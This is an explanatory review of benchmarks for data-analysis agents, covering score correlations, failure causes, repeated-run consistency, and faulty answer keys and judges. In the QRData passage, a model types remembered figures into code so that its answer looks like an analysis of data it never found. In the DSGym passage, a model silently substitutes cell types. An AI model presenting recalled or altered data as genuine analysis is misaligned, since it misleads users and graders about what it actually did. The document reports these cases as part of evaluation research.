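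The two agent tests don't fully agree either. Kimi K2's post-trained version came fourth of the ten on SWE-bench Verified and eighth on Terminal-Bench. The rank correlation between the two tests, calculated from the team's published scores, is about 0.83. RepoBench, a simple code-completion test, predicted the future agents' ranking on SWE-bench Verified about as well, with a correlation of 0.830.

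The team's own method did better, with rank correlations between 0.867 and 0.964. It takes a recorded run in which a strong agent solved a task and finds the step where the software's tests first passed. It then gives the base model everything that came before and checks how well the model handles that step. This is good evidence that a short test can predict long work if it starts in the middle of that work. However, the team chose the recorded runs for its own method, and each final agent went through a different company's post-training. Yu and colleagues warn against reading too much into small differences.

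None of the later tasks in this study were data analyses, so the results apply to data analysis only by analogy. They are still a reason to doubt that a high score for writing short functions is enough to choose a model for long analyses.

### General ability and release dates

Benchmark scores may rise together because newer models are better at almost everything. In that case, a coding score would predict a data-analysis score, but so would a maths score, and the correlation would be weak evidence of a specific link between coding and data analysis.

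Zhu (2026) tested this idea in *One Capability or Many?*, using a leaderboard snapshot from July 2026. The data cover twelve benchmarks, including tests of academic knowledge, scientific coding, command-line work and professional tasks, but no dedicated data-science benchmark. Across the 96 model configurations (one model at one effort setting) with scores on all twelve, the average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.79.

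Zhu then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores move together. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar factor, which explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The two results aren't independent, because both studies used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

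A model's release date accounted for about half the variation in Zhu's main factor. Zhu therefore recommends comparing models within one release window, so that general improvement over time doesn't decide the result. This also narrows the range of scores, since models released in the same few months tend to be similar. Epoch AI gives the same warning about the effect of time on its own correlations. One of its benchmarks has scores for models from 2019 to 2025, and the 2025 models will score higher on almost any two tests.

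Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the others. For the four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, the plain average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation, and a method with three factors accounted for 81%. Overall ability therefore predicted most of a new score, and the kind of ability added a little, though this improvement disappeared with statistical models based on decision trees.

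This method would be a useful check on DataSciBench. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues cite its high correlations with coding tests as support for the benchmark, and also argue that it reveals skills those tests miss. Both claims can be true, but a high correlation supports only the first. To support the second, the team would have to show that the other benchmarks together don't fully predict DataSciBench scores.

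There is some evidence that two models with the same overall ability can differ at long tasks that use tools, which would include data analysis. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one main dimension that captured about half the variation in a large set of benchmark scores. A smaller second dimension separated models that were good at agentic tasks from models that were good at maths and vision, and the five models at the agentic end were all versions of Claude. However, the second dimension was only borderline significant, and all the models listed at either end are now old.

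Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the dominant dimension. Models may have one deep ability that improves everything, or developers may work on every popular skill at the same time. In the first case, a better coding model should also be better at data analysis, but in the second, it will be better only if its developer also trained it for analysis.

Studies with smaller samples give mixed results. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one component explained 90% of the variation in five benchmarks across 19 models, but the correlation between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a set of hard knowledge questions, was only 0.04. Some pairs of benchmarks shared as few as five models, so this low correlation may be partly due to chance.

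*LiveBench* (2024) compared coding and data-analysis scores for 40 models. Coding scores correlated with maths and reasoning scores, while data-analysis scores correlated fairly well with language scores, probably because the language and data-analysis tasks both require a model to repeat much of its prompt with specific changes, such as fixing typos or changing the format of a table. These tasks have little in common with finding out why sales fell, so a benchmark's category label is a poor guide to what its correlations mean.

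### Close comparisons in 2026

For the best current models, coding test scores are poor predictors of even other coding results. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) argues that the SWE-bench leaderboard can no longer rank its top entries. Two models can also have similar totals but very different strengths. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven models on engineering tasks in unfamiliar software projects, and the task scores of the two leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had a correlation of only 0.42. They differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra on six. A slightly different set of tasks might have reversed their order, so their ranking on this test is a weak basis for guessing which is the better analyst.

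Scoring rules can also affect how closely two benchmarks agree. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compared GSO and SWE-fficiency, two benchmarks in which agents make existing code run faster. Their rankings of the same eight submissions had a correlation of 0.452. Scoring the SWE-fficiency results with a rule like GSO's raised the correlation to 0.762, while scoring the GSO results with SWE-fficiency's rule lowered it to 0.238. Data-analysis benchmarks use more varied rules than these, including exact matching, partial credit and LLM judges, so some of the disagreement between coding and data-analysis scores may come from the grading.

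Training a model for one coding benchmark makes its score on that benchmark an even weaker predictor of its data-analysis score. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) compared models tuned for SWE-bench with their original versions. The tuned models did much better on SWE-bench but generally no better on LiveCodeBench or on a separate set of tasks involving Django, a web framework. If the gains don't carry over to other coding tests, there is little reason to expect them to carry over to data analysis.

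A function-writing test may also leave out a step that matters in analysis, such as finding the right data, in which case its scores can't predict failures at that step. In *CODA-BENCH* (2026), agents must find the right data among hundreds of files. Even the best agents failed to identify it in nearly 20% of tasks, although they do well on ordinary coding benchmarks.

General coding agents can compete with specialised data-analysis tools. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) compared Claude Code with two such tools, Julius AI and MorphMind. Julius AI did not beat Claude Code overall. MorphMind did, which the report attributes to its clearer separation of exploring the data, choosing a modelling strategy, running the code and interpreting the results. Planning therefore seems to add something beyond coding skill.

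*What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* followed this comparison across several generations of models. On questions about relational databases, the specialised agent at first beat a general coding agent on both accuracy and token use. That lead disappeared as the models improved, even though the coding agent had no software written for data tasks. This is good evidence that progress in coding agents carries over to data analysis from one generation to the next. But generations of models differ widely in ability, so the result doesn't help anyone choose between two models released in the same month.

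## What goes wrong in long analyses

An agent can fail a long analysis by writing bad code, choosing a bad plan, using the wrong files or misunderstanding the data. It can also fail simply because the task is long. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and mistakes at different steps are independent, it will get ten steps in a row right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 90% per step, it will do so about 35% of the time. An agent with no particular weakness could therefore still fail most long analyses.

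Real agents differ from this calculation because they can notice some of their errors. A program that crashes returns an error message, and an agent that caught and fixed half its mistakes would finish ten steps correctly 78% of the time instead of 60%. But many mistakes produce no message. If an agent assumes that a column of amounts is in euros when it is in cents, the code still runs, and every later step uses the wrong amounts.

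Mistakes also tend to cluster. Suppose two agents each get 90% of their steps right over many ten-step analyses. One makes its mistakes at random, so about 35% of its analyses are fully correct. The other starts one analysis in ten from a wrong assumption, gets every step of that analysis wrong, and makes no other mistakes, so 90% of its analyses are fully correct. The success rate for single steps therefore doesn't determine the success rate for whole analyses. Researchers can learn more by changing one part of a task, such as the documentation or the number of files, and measuring how much the score changes.

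### Easy and hard questions about the same files

DABstep has 72 easy and 378 hard questions about the same files from the payments company Adyen. The files include a table of 138,236 card payments, a list of fee rules and a manual. An agent can answer most easy questions from one table. A hard question might ask how a merchant's fees would change if it changed business category. The agent has to learn from the manual how fees depend on the category, find the rules that apply and then recalculate the fees.

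The table combines results from Egg and colleagues, who tested models in early 2025, and Nie and colleagues, who tested newer ones for their 2026 paper in a different scaffold:

| Model | Tested by | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Egg and colleagues | 77.78% | 5.03% |
| GPT-4.1 | Egg and colleagues | 80.56% | 12.43% |
| o4-mini | Egg and colleagues | 76.39% | 14.55% |
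| GPT-4o | Nie and colleagues | 73.61% | 7.41% |
| GPT-5.1, high effort | Nie and colleagues | 73.61% | 13.23% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | Nie and colleagues | 75.00% | 28.31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Nie and colleagues | 83.33% | 37.04% |

o4-mini answered 76.39% of the easy questions correctly and 14.55% of the hard ones, and the extra steps in the hard questions can't explain a gap this large. In the examples that Egg and colleagues give, an easy question takes at least three steps and a hard one at least six. If each easy question took three independent steps, o4-mini got each step right about 91% of the time and should have answered about 58% of six-step questions correctly. At that rate, the hard questions would need about 21 steps to bring the score down to 14.55%.

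The hard questions differ mainly in how much they depend on the manual. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026), a study of agents that query databases, used 332 of the hard questions and found that 294 concerned fees. None needs unusual database code, but an agent that reads only the column names and writes sensible code gets "a clean, wrong number".

Egg and colleagues found a similar pattern when they read the failed runs. Agents often started calculating before reading the part of the manual that defined the terms. They usually followed rules that the manual stated outright, such as formulas, but were much more likely to fail when a rule was only implied or when one rule changed the meaning of another. The team suggests this happens because models connect passages with similar wording more easily than passages with related ideas, but they call their observations preliminary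 and didn't test this explanation.

Some failures had nothing to do with analysis. Agents sometimes rounded incorrectly or wrote a sentence where the question required a number. A few reasoning models scored close to zero until the team gave them a different prompt, and most models were limited to ten steps per question. The 2025 scores therefore understate what the models could do.

The hard questions also have limited variety, because Egg and colleagues made all 378 from 23 core questions by changing the merchant, the month or a threshold. Each core question has about 16 versions, so an agent that misreads one fee rule can get about 16 questions wrong. The hard score is therefore a good check of whether an agent applies a rule consistently, but a rough measure of how many different analyses it can do.

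Sources from 2026 disagree about how well the best agents do. The system in *Data Agents* (2026) scored 94.44% on the easy questions and 50.79% on the hard ones, while a system using Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.50% and 45.24%. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* puts the credible named entries on the leaderboard much lower, at around 20–26% on the hard questions, including Adyen's own entry with GPT-5.4 at 22.2%. Adyen and Hugging Face's *DABStep Leaderboard* lists every new submission as unvalidated at first, so the higher scores need more caution. But Nie and colleagues measured Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 37.04% in a separate test, so 26% looks too low as an upper limit.

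### When the answer depends on long documentation

DABstep's manual is only about 22,000 characters long. In *LongDA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the documentation for each question averages 263,000 tokens, more than many models can read at once. Its 505 questions come from 30 official reports on 17 US national surveys, covering subjects such as health, work and education. The agent gets the raw survey data and the documentation, but not the report, and has to reproduce the published figures.

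To estimate a national figure from survey data, an agent must find which coded column holds the information, work out which people the figure covers, and apply the survey weights, which correct for groups that the survey sampled too heavily or too lightly. An agent that ignores the weights gets a plausible figure for the people who answered the survey, but it may differ from the figure for the country.

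An answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the published figure or within 1 of it, whichever range is wider. This is generous for small figures. For example, if the published rate is 4%, any answer from 3% to 5% passes. GPT-5 had the highest score, 69.16%.

Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents struggle mainly to find information in the documents. Their best evidence is that GPT-5's score fell from 69.16% to 58.30% when they removed its keyword search tool. More reasoning didn't help, as GPT-5 scored 68.91% at a higher reasoning setting and DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse with explicit reasoning (47.82%) than without it (53.00%).

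Their figures also point to a simpler cause of failure, which is that many agents didn't deliver a usable answer. The team reports how many answers had the required structure, so it is possible to work out how many of those were correct:

| Model | Usable answers | Correct answers | Correct, of the usable ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.09% | 69.16% | 75.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.33% | 53.00% | 78.7% |
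| GLM-4.7 | 27.13% | 19.18% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.50% | 40.81% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 50.50% | 28.27% | 56.0% |

When DeepSeek-V3.2 gave a usable answer, it was right about as often as GPT-5. GLM-4.7 was right almost as often, although its overall score was 50 points lower. The GLM and Kimi models sometimes repeated themselves, and GLM-4.7 used 81 of its 100 permitted steps on an average set of questions. Running out of steps probably lost it more points than misreading the documents did. This comparison somewhat overstates the weaker models' accuracy if the questions they finished were the easier ones.

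### Finding the right files

In both DABstep and LongDA, the agent knows which files to work with. In *CODA-BENCH* (2026), it has to find them. The 1,009 tasks come from Kaggle, where people publish datasets and the notebooks in which they analyse them. *CODA-BENCH* links datasets that appear in the same notebooks and divides the resulting network of 21,122 datasets into groups on related subjects. For each task, the agent gets all the files in one group, 980 on average, of which only one or two matter. A typical task is to find the five most common genres of TV show, without being told which file to use.

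The team scores the search for files and the answer separately. In the best setup, GPT-5.5 used exactly the right files in 83.0% of tasks and gave the right answer in 61.1%. These percentages partly reflect the team's use of a language model to rewrite questions that other models solved too easily, so a low score doesn't mean that ordinary requests are this hard.

An experiment on the 119 hardest tasks measured the effect of file search more directly, by comparing agents that were told which files to use with agents that had to find them. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 45.4% to 73.1% when told the files, and GPT-5.5 in the OpenHands scaffold improved from 44.5% to 68.9%. (The main results give Claude Code 42.9% on these tasks, so its gain may have been slightly larger.) Knowing the right files removed about half of the failures. Some of the gain may have come from a hint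 about the method, since an agent told to use two particular files also learns that it has to combine them.

Team members then sorted 200 failed runs by cause. For GPT-5.5, 44.0% of the failures came from code generation, 33.0% from finding the data and 6.5% from crashes or timeouts. For Kimi K2.6, a weaker model, finding the data was the largest cause, at 40.7%. The label "code generation" is misleading because the team uses it for incorrect analysis logic, so a program that joins two tables on the wrong column counts as a code error even if it runs perfectly. Code that failed to run caused few of either model's failures.

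Having many files did not clearly lower accuracy by itself. Across 30 of the groups, accuracy correlated only weakly with the number of files (−0.271), and that correlation could be due to chance. Accuracy correlated more strongly with the share of files that were relevant (0.466), and it tended to fall as the total size of the data rose (−0.461). In several groups with more than 8 GB of data, GPT-5.5 got almost nothing right.

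In *KramaBench*, Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller benefit from giving agents the right files. Their 104 tasks come from published studies and reports in six fields, including astronomy, law and wildfire prevention. Each field has its own collection of files, some messy. The best agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a research version of the smolagents scaffold, scored 55.83% when it had to search the whole collection and 60.67% when it was given only the files it needed.

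The two benchmarks probably disagree because their file collections differ. *CODA-BENCH* deliberately includes extra files on subjects similar to those of the right ones. In KramaBench, 62 of the 104 tasks have fewer than 40 files, so there is less to search.

The way an agent searches for files matters too. Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues also built DS-Guru, a simple scaffold that shows the model one small sample of every file and doesn't let it look further. DS-Guru therefore can't recover from a bad first guess, as an agent that keeps opening files can. With OpenAI's o3 model, its score rose from 24.98% to 43.71% when it received only the files it needed. On the legal tasks, which have 136 files, its score rose from 9.26% to 61.03%.

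### Plausible plans and wrong details

KramaBench also separates planning from carrying out the plan. For each task, it lists the operations that any correct solution must include, such as identifying the column that holds the temperature. These operations were turned into 633 subtasks with their own answers. KramaBench tests a model on the whole task, on single subtasks, and on how many of the necessary operations its program includes. A language model judges that third measure.

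The table gives o3's scores in DS-Guru:

| What the model received | Whole tasks | Necessary operations in its plan | Single subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and the file names | 5.87% | 39.75% | 10.69% |
| Also a sample of each file | 16.67% | 41.71% | 17.33% |
| Also the results and error messages from its code | 24.98% | 37.99% | 22.05% |

The planning score hardly changes from row to row. The model wrote almost as complete a plan from the file names alone as it did after seeing the data, so the plan probably came mostly from general knowledge of how such analyses go. Letting the model see the data and the error messages raised its score on whole tasks more than fourfold. Further repair attempts added little, even when the team allowed 20 rounds.

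The results don't support the team's summary that agents may handle isolated tasks but struggle to join them. In the last row, o3 did slightly better on whole tasks than on the subtasks. Each task has about six subtasks, so if an agent needed to get all of them right, a 22% success rate on each would leave almost no complete solutions. One likely reason for o3's result is that a short question is harder to interpret out of context than in the middle of an analysis. The scoring also gives partial credit on some numerical questions, where an answer that is 50% too high earns 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67 points.

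The 22.05% for subtasks is also not comparable with the 55.83% for the best agent on whole tasks, because the first figure comes from DS-Guru and the second from smolagents.

A KramaBench question about beach water quality shows what "understanding the data" involves. The agent must work out how often bacteria at a particular beach exceeded the safe level in the summer of 2016, filling in missing values from other years. The data mark missing values with the letter "M", which is easy to overlook in a small sample of rows. DS-Guru ran into the resulting errors but didn't trace them to the "M", while smolagents could go back to the file and check.

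The other question depends on the number of beaches. The "Beach Name" column combines the beach's name with the sampling location, so one beach can appear under several names. Both scaffolds got the count wrong. Code that counts the distinct names runs without an error, but it doesn't give the number of beaches.

Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues also found that agents often failed because they didn't ask for a clarification they needed. This happened in 24% of tasks with o3 and 43% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team expected a person to work out the answer from the files, and nine data-science practitioners who tried the tasks scored 76.75%, well above the agents. The gap in understanding may be larger than these scores suggest, since the agents' scores fell sharply when the team disguised names and numbers that the models might have remembered.

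### Early assumptions that agents keep

*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) introduced the Data Agent Benchmark, a separate test from DABstep. It spreads the data for each question across at least two database systems. The same customer might have a different identifier in each one, or the identifier might be somewhere in a block of text. According to hamel.dev's *Evals for Data Agents*, which summarises a talk on the benchmark by the researcher Shreya Shankar, agents failed more often because of wrong plans and wrong implementations than because they chose the wrong data. They often wrote a plan at the start and kept to it after the data had contradicted it.

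Better data preparation can prevent many of these failures. The benchmark's reference agent, which uses Claude Opus 4.6, scored 55.51%. *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (2026) reports that a specialised agent scored 84.13%, and 94.67% when it also used a learned record of which pieces of data are equivalent to choose its evidence. Much of this benchmark involves matching records across databases, so a system built for that has an advantage it wouldn't have on a question about fee rules.

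Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) gives stronger evidence of early mistakes that persist. Artificial Analysis wrote 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents, such as trade statistics, financial models and government budgets, and keeps them private to limit contamination. It classified 1,567 failed attempts by ten leading models into seven categories, which could overlap. The most common problem, found in 57% of failures, was settling on a wrong source or interpretation early and defending it for the rest of the run.

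The models also had different weaknesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview usually accepted what the documents said but made modelling, scale or aggregation mistakes in 51% of its failures. Grok 4.5 understood technical terms better than most of the other models, but in 54% of its failures it replaced the evidence in the documents with its own assumptions. Checking the arithmetic would help more with Gemini's failures than with Grok's, because Grok may correctly calculate the answer to the wrong question.

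### Asking the same question five times

Most of the scores above are averages, which don't show whether an agent solves the same questions every time. Artificial Analysis ran every AA-AnalystAgent question five times per model. Its main score is pass^5, the share of questions that a model gets right on all five attempts:

| Model, August 2026 | Right on an average attempt | Right on all five attempts |
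|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 64% | 41% |

Claude Opus 5 answered 54% of questions correctly on all five attempts, and its success rate on the other 46% was only about 22%. With its overall success rate of 64%, it would have got all five attempts right on only 11% of questions if every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent. It solved some questions nearly every time and others almost never.

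Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the same average as Claude but was much less predictable. It solved 81% of the questions at least once, but on 40% of them it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Its success rate on those questions was a little over 50%. An analyst who asks a question only once can't easily tell whether it is one of these, and would have to check every answer.

The ranking of the top models is less certain than the pattern. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 (49%) were within four questions of one another, and a different set of 80 questions could easily reverse their order. GPT-5.5 had the best average, but Claude Opus 5 had the best pass^5.

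*Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues, 2026) reports much less consistency in a more open-ended task. In its simulated supply chain, some producers deliver bad batches of certain goods, but the data doesn't label any batch as bad. The agent has to trace deliveries through a wholesaler to the shops, connect them with falling sales, and list the producer-product combinations responsible.

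Each run's score is the Jaccard index, the number of correct combinations in the agent's list divided by the number of combinations in either its list or the true one. If there are four bad combinations and the agent lists three of them plus one that isn't bad, it scores 3/5, or 0.6. The team tested 15 configurations of models and reasoning settings under four conditions, with five runs in each.

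They then lowered each average score according to how much the runs varied:

adjusted score = mean × e^(−2.25 × CV^0.88)

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. If two agents both average 0.6, one with a standard deviation of 0.06 has a CV of 0.1 and an adjusted score of 0.45, while one with a standard deviation of 0.3 has a CV of 0.5 and an adjusted score of 0.18.

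GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting did best by a wide margin, with an average of 0.87 and an adjusted score of 0.70. Across all 15 configurations, the average was 0.36 and the adjusted score 0.15. Some configurations got perfect scores on some runs, so the data contained enough information to solve the problem. Łabędzki and colleagues concluded that most models couldn't reliably find a working strategy.

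How much the formula lowers a score is somewhat arbitrary. The team took 2.25 and 0.88 from prospect theory, which describes how people feel about losing money in gambles and has no direct connection to the work of checking an analysis. The choice affects the rankings. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which averaged 0.50, finished above GPT-5.2, which averaged 0.65, because its runs varied less. A company that always runs an analysis several times and has an expert compare the results might reasonably prefer GPT-5.2. Five runs per condition are also too few to measure variation precisely.

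Neither a clearer prompt nor added summary tables helped the agents, which averaged 0.41 in the original condition, 0.39 with the clearer prompt and 0.40 with the tables. When the team changed the simulation so that bad batches left a weaker trace in the data, the average fell to 0.23. So these agents didn't fail mainly because they misunderstood the request.

More reasoning had mixed effects. It raised GPT-5.4's average from 0.37 to 0.87, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lower at its high setting (0.34) than at its low one (0.46). On LongDA, extra reasoning didn't help. Reasoning is probably more useful when an agent must work out a strategy than when it must find a definition on a particular page, but one simulated business problem is weak evidence for a general rule.

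## Can the answer keys and graders be trusted?

An agent can also fail a long analysis because the reference answer is wrong. Whoever writes the answer key has to do the same analysis and, like the agent, can make a mistake at any step. An expert who gets each step right 98% of the time would get ten steps in a row right only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), so without further checks nearly one in five ten-step keys would be wrong. One mistake can also make many keys wrong, because benchmark makers sometimes write a dozen or more versions of one question, as in DABstep.

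Scores can be unreliable even when the answer key is correct, because models can answer some questions without opening the data, graders can reject good work, and two teams can get very different results from the same agent.

### Wrong and ambiguous answer keys

For DSGym, Nie and colleagues read every question in DAEval and in the statistics set QRData. They dropped questions that nobody could score fairly and corrected smaller faults, such as rounding instructions that didn't match the key. One QRData question asked which of two causal claims was more likely, but both claims read "L tibia pain causes L tibia pain". One DAEval question asked whether vaccination rates differed significantly between countries that used different vaccines, and required a yes-or-no answer and a p-value, but the key contained only the "no".

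After the team also removed questions that models could answer without the data, 181 of DAEval's 257 questions remained, a loss of about 30%. Faulty questions probably account for more of this loss than questions answerable without the data. If a model scores 90% with the files and its score falls by 86.8% without them, it still answers about 12% of the questions correctly, or roughly 30 of the 257. That would leave more than 40 removed questions with a fault in the question or the answer key. This rough estimate suggests that the three experts who reviewed DAEval before its release missed many faults.

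It's hard to tell how much the corrections raised DAEval scores, because changing the scaffold alone had moved GPT-4o's score by about 20 points in Yang and colleagues' tests.

The effect of wrong keys is clearer in text-to-SQL benchmarks, where a model turns a question into a database query and a grader compares the result with that of a reference query. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found faults in 52.8% of the 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev. They also found faults in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions whose reference queries were public. (Spider's makers have since updated their reference queries.)

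One Spider question asks for the weather near latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, which is in the Persian Gulf. The reference query swaps the two numbers and looks up a place in Ukraine. A BIRD question asks which special school has the most pupils in grades 1 through 12, but the reference query also counts kindergarten.

These rates count ambiguous questions as well as wrong queries, and a faulty query can still give the right result. The BIRD query, for example, finds the right school if the one with the most pupils overall also has the most in grades 1 to 12. A perfect agent could therefore score above 47.2% despite a 52.8% fault rate, and one agent, CHESS, scored 62% on a sample of uncorrected BIRD questions.

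Jin and Zhu measured the effect on scores by correcting that sample, 100 questions drawn at random from the 1,534 in BIRD's development set, and running 16 open-source agents on both the original and corrected questions. The agents' scores changed by between −7% and +31% of their original values, and some agents moved up or down nine places in the ranking. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first.

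| Ranking on the 100 uncorrected questions, compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ranking on the full set, also uncorrected | 0.85 |
| Ranking on the same 100 questions after correction | 0.32 |

The correlation of 0.85 means that these 100 questions reproduce the leaderboard's order fairly well. The correlation of 0.32 is between results on two versions of the same questions, so it is low mostly because of the corrections, not the choice of questions. With 16 agents, a correlation of 0.32 could easily be due to chance. A team that picked its agent from the public leaderboard may therefore have learned little about which one answers questions correctly.

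BIRD's makers had two annotators work independently and an expert review the results. Jin and Zhu added a reviewing agent that uses OpenAI's o3 language model. It runs up to 30 rounds of test queries against the database and writes a report on each question. Human experts then decide whether each reported fault is real. They confirmed 83% of the agent's reports on BIRD Mini-Dev and 89% on Spider.

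The agent also caught about 138 of the 161 faults that an earlier human audit of BIRD Mini-Dev had found, and about 90 that the audit had missed. People then found about 35 more by looking for the same kinds of mistake elsewhere. The method is cheap enough to use on any benchmark with a few hundred questions. People still need to check the agent's reports, because about one in six of those on BIRD was wrong.

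### Questions that models answer without the data

A question about a data file should be impossible to answer without the file. To check this, Nie and colleagues gave five leading models the questions that had passed their audit, without the files, and removed any question that at least three of the models answered correctly.

When models were not given the files, accuracy fell by only 44.4% on DiscoveryBench, a benchmark of scientific discovery from data. It fell by even less on QRData, where a model that scores 60% with the files would still score about 36% without them. Earlier QRData scores are therefore much weaker evidence of a model's ability to work with data than they seem, while DAEval scores are mostly sound evidence of it.

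One QRData question asks whether a variable called "smoke" is numerical or categorical. A model reasoned that such a column usually records whether somebody smokes and answered "categorical". That is a sensible guess, but the question doesn't test data analysis.

In the other question, the model had to say which group of migraine patients more often became pain-free after acupuncture. It recognised the study from a statistics textbook, looked for the data file anyway and didn't find it. It then typed the figures into a program from memory (10 of 43 treated patients and 2 of 46 in the control group) and calculated the percentages. The answer was right and the program ran. This is worse than a lucky guess because a grader who read only the code and its output might mistake it for a real analysis.

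The three-out-of-five rule removes some good questions by chance. If five models guess independently, at least three will be right 21% of the time on a question with three options and half the time on a question with two. Real models tend to make the same guesses, so the true rates will differ, but the rule is clearly more likely to remove multiple-choice questions than questions that need a number. It also keeps questions that one or two of the models could answer blind.

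Every model scored lower on QRData after the team removed these questions, losing up to about 21% of its original score. Removing them lowers the average even for an agent that always opens the file, because questions that models can answer without the data are usually easy. The differences between models are more informative. Small open models lost the most, which suggests that they had relied more on guesses and memory. The models that Nie and colleagues had trained on complete agent runs lost much less.

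Removing questions also shrinks a benchmark. KramaBench kept its questions and disguised the names and numbers instead, which shows how much a model relies on memory. But this takes more work and wouldn't help with the "smoke" question, which a model can answer from general knowledge alone.

### How often experts agree with LLM judges

Open-ended reports need a judge, and the evidence on whether LLM judges agree with experts is mixed. GPT-4 disagreed with experts too often to grade DAEval, while DataSciBench's chart judge agreed with people fairly well.

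*Counsel* (2026) had human reviewers check the model judges' reasons as well as their verdicts. Two open models, one of them run at two reasoning settings, judged an agent's work on DA-Code tasks step by step and flagged the steps that seemed wrong. Three data scientists with more than ten years' experience then reviewed each flag. On a shared batch of 15 runs (not all from DA-Code), the reviewers agreed with one another at 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

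| Judge, on DA-Code | Steps flagged | Real error, sound reason | Real error, poor reason | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 55 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 28 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 44 | 43% | 34% | 23% |

When the best judge flagged a step, it had found a real error 87% of the time, but it explained the error properly only 60% of the time. It may be good enough to estimate how many steps went wrong, but its explanations aren't reliable enough to tell a developer why. This also weakens studies that use a language model to sort agents' failures by cause, unless people have checked a sample.

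The numbers are small, and stronger judges now exist. The reviewers also looked only at flagged steps, so the results don't show how many errors the judges missed. The judges must have missed some, since in the same runs GPT-OSS-120B correctly explained 33 errors at its high setting and only 14 at its low one. They were also at a disadvantage compared with a grader of finished work, because they saw only the steps up to the one they were judging. In one example, a judge flagged a reasonable intermediate step too early.

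*Counsel* doesn't measure agreement on whole reports, which is what DAComp and DSAEval depend on. For those benchmarks, the best safeguard is to have experts grade a sample of the same reports with the same rubric and to publish how often they agree with the judge. The sample should include reports from several agents, because a judge that marks every agent down equally still ranks them correctly, but one that gives higher scores to a particular writing style can misrank them.

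### Exact matching and the 50 remaining tasks

Exact matching doesn't rely on a judge, but it can reject correct work. In one DA-Code task, the agent had to fill in a table of purchase statistics for Android and iOS users, and it gave the average price for women on Android as 400.75. The reference value was 400.7475035663338, and the task didn't specify rounding, so the grader failed the agent. A tolerance of 0.01 would have passed every number in the table. Nie and colleagues allow a similar small tolerance in DSGym.

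The same task has another fault. Its instructions ask for total purchases, the average purchase and the number of purchases, but the reference table contains the mean, the median and the standard deviation. The agent's columns matched the reference table, presumably because it followed the template file instead of the instructions.

Because of problems like these, *Counsel* filtered DA-Code before using it. It took the two categories that looked most reliable, data insights and data manipulation, ran o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on every task in them, and discarded any task on which fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. This left 50 of the 152 tasks that the DA-Code paper reports for these categories.

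The other 102 were not necessarily faulty. A task on which most attempts fail may have a bad key or may simply be hard, and the filter removes it either way. The team accepted this bias because it wanted runs with few false failures, which suited a study of judges. Using the filter to repair DA-Code would be a mistake, since it would remove the tasks that separate strong agents from weak ones. DAEval took a similar risk by keeping only the labels that an agent had produced three times in a row.

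A better way to find bad keys is to have experts read the tasks that strong agents fail, especially when several agents agree on the same "wrong" answer. This takes more work than running a filter, but it keeps the hard tasks that are sound.

### When two analysts would give different answers

Some answer keys are correct but unfair because another answer is just as good. In one DAEval question, the agent must delete the Titanic passengers with no recorded cabin and replace missing ages with "the median age of all passengers". Qwen3-Coder calculated the median before deleting anyone and got 28.0. The key is 36.0, the median of the remaining passengers. Nie and colleagues class this as a failure to follow instructions, but it is at least as natural to read "all passengers" as including those who were deleted.

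In another DAEval question, the agent must find which of the other numerical variables correlates most strongly with countries' happiness scores. The answer key is "Happiness Rank". Claude Sonnet 4 excluded that column because it is only the score in another form, and chose GDP per capita. This broke the explicit instruction to consider all the other numerical variables, but most analysts would have done the same, since a country's rank can't explain its score.

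Answer keys for specialist tasks can depend on conventions that outsiders may not know. One of the biology tasks that Nie and colleagues wrote for DSGym asks for a comparison of gene activity in blood and lung cells, but no cells in the file are labeled "blood". The expert who wrote the key used spleen cells instead, which the team calls a common substitute, and got 0.0668. Qwen3-Coder used lymph node cells and got 0.1761. The model was at fault for not telling the user about its substitution, but the key also depends on a substitution that the question never mentions.

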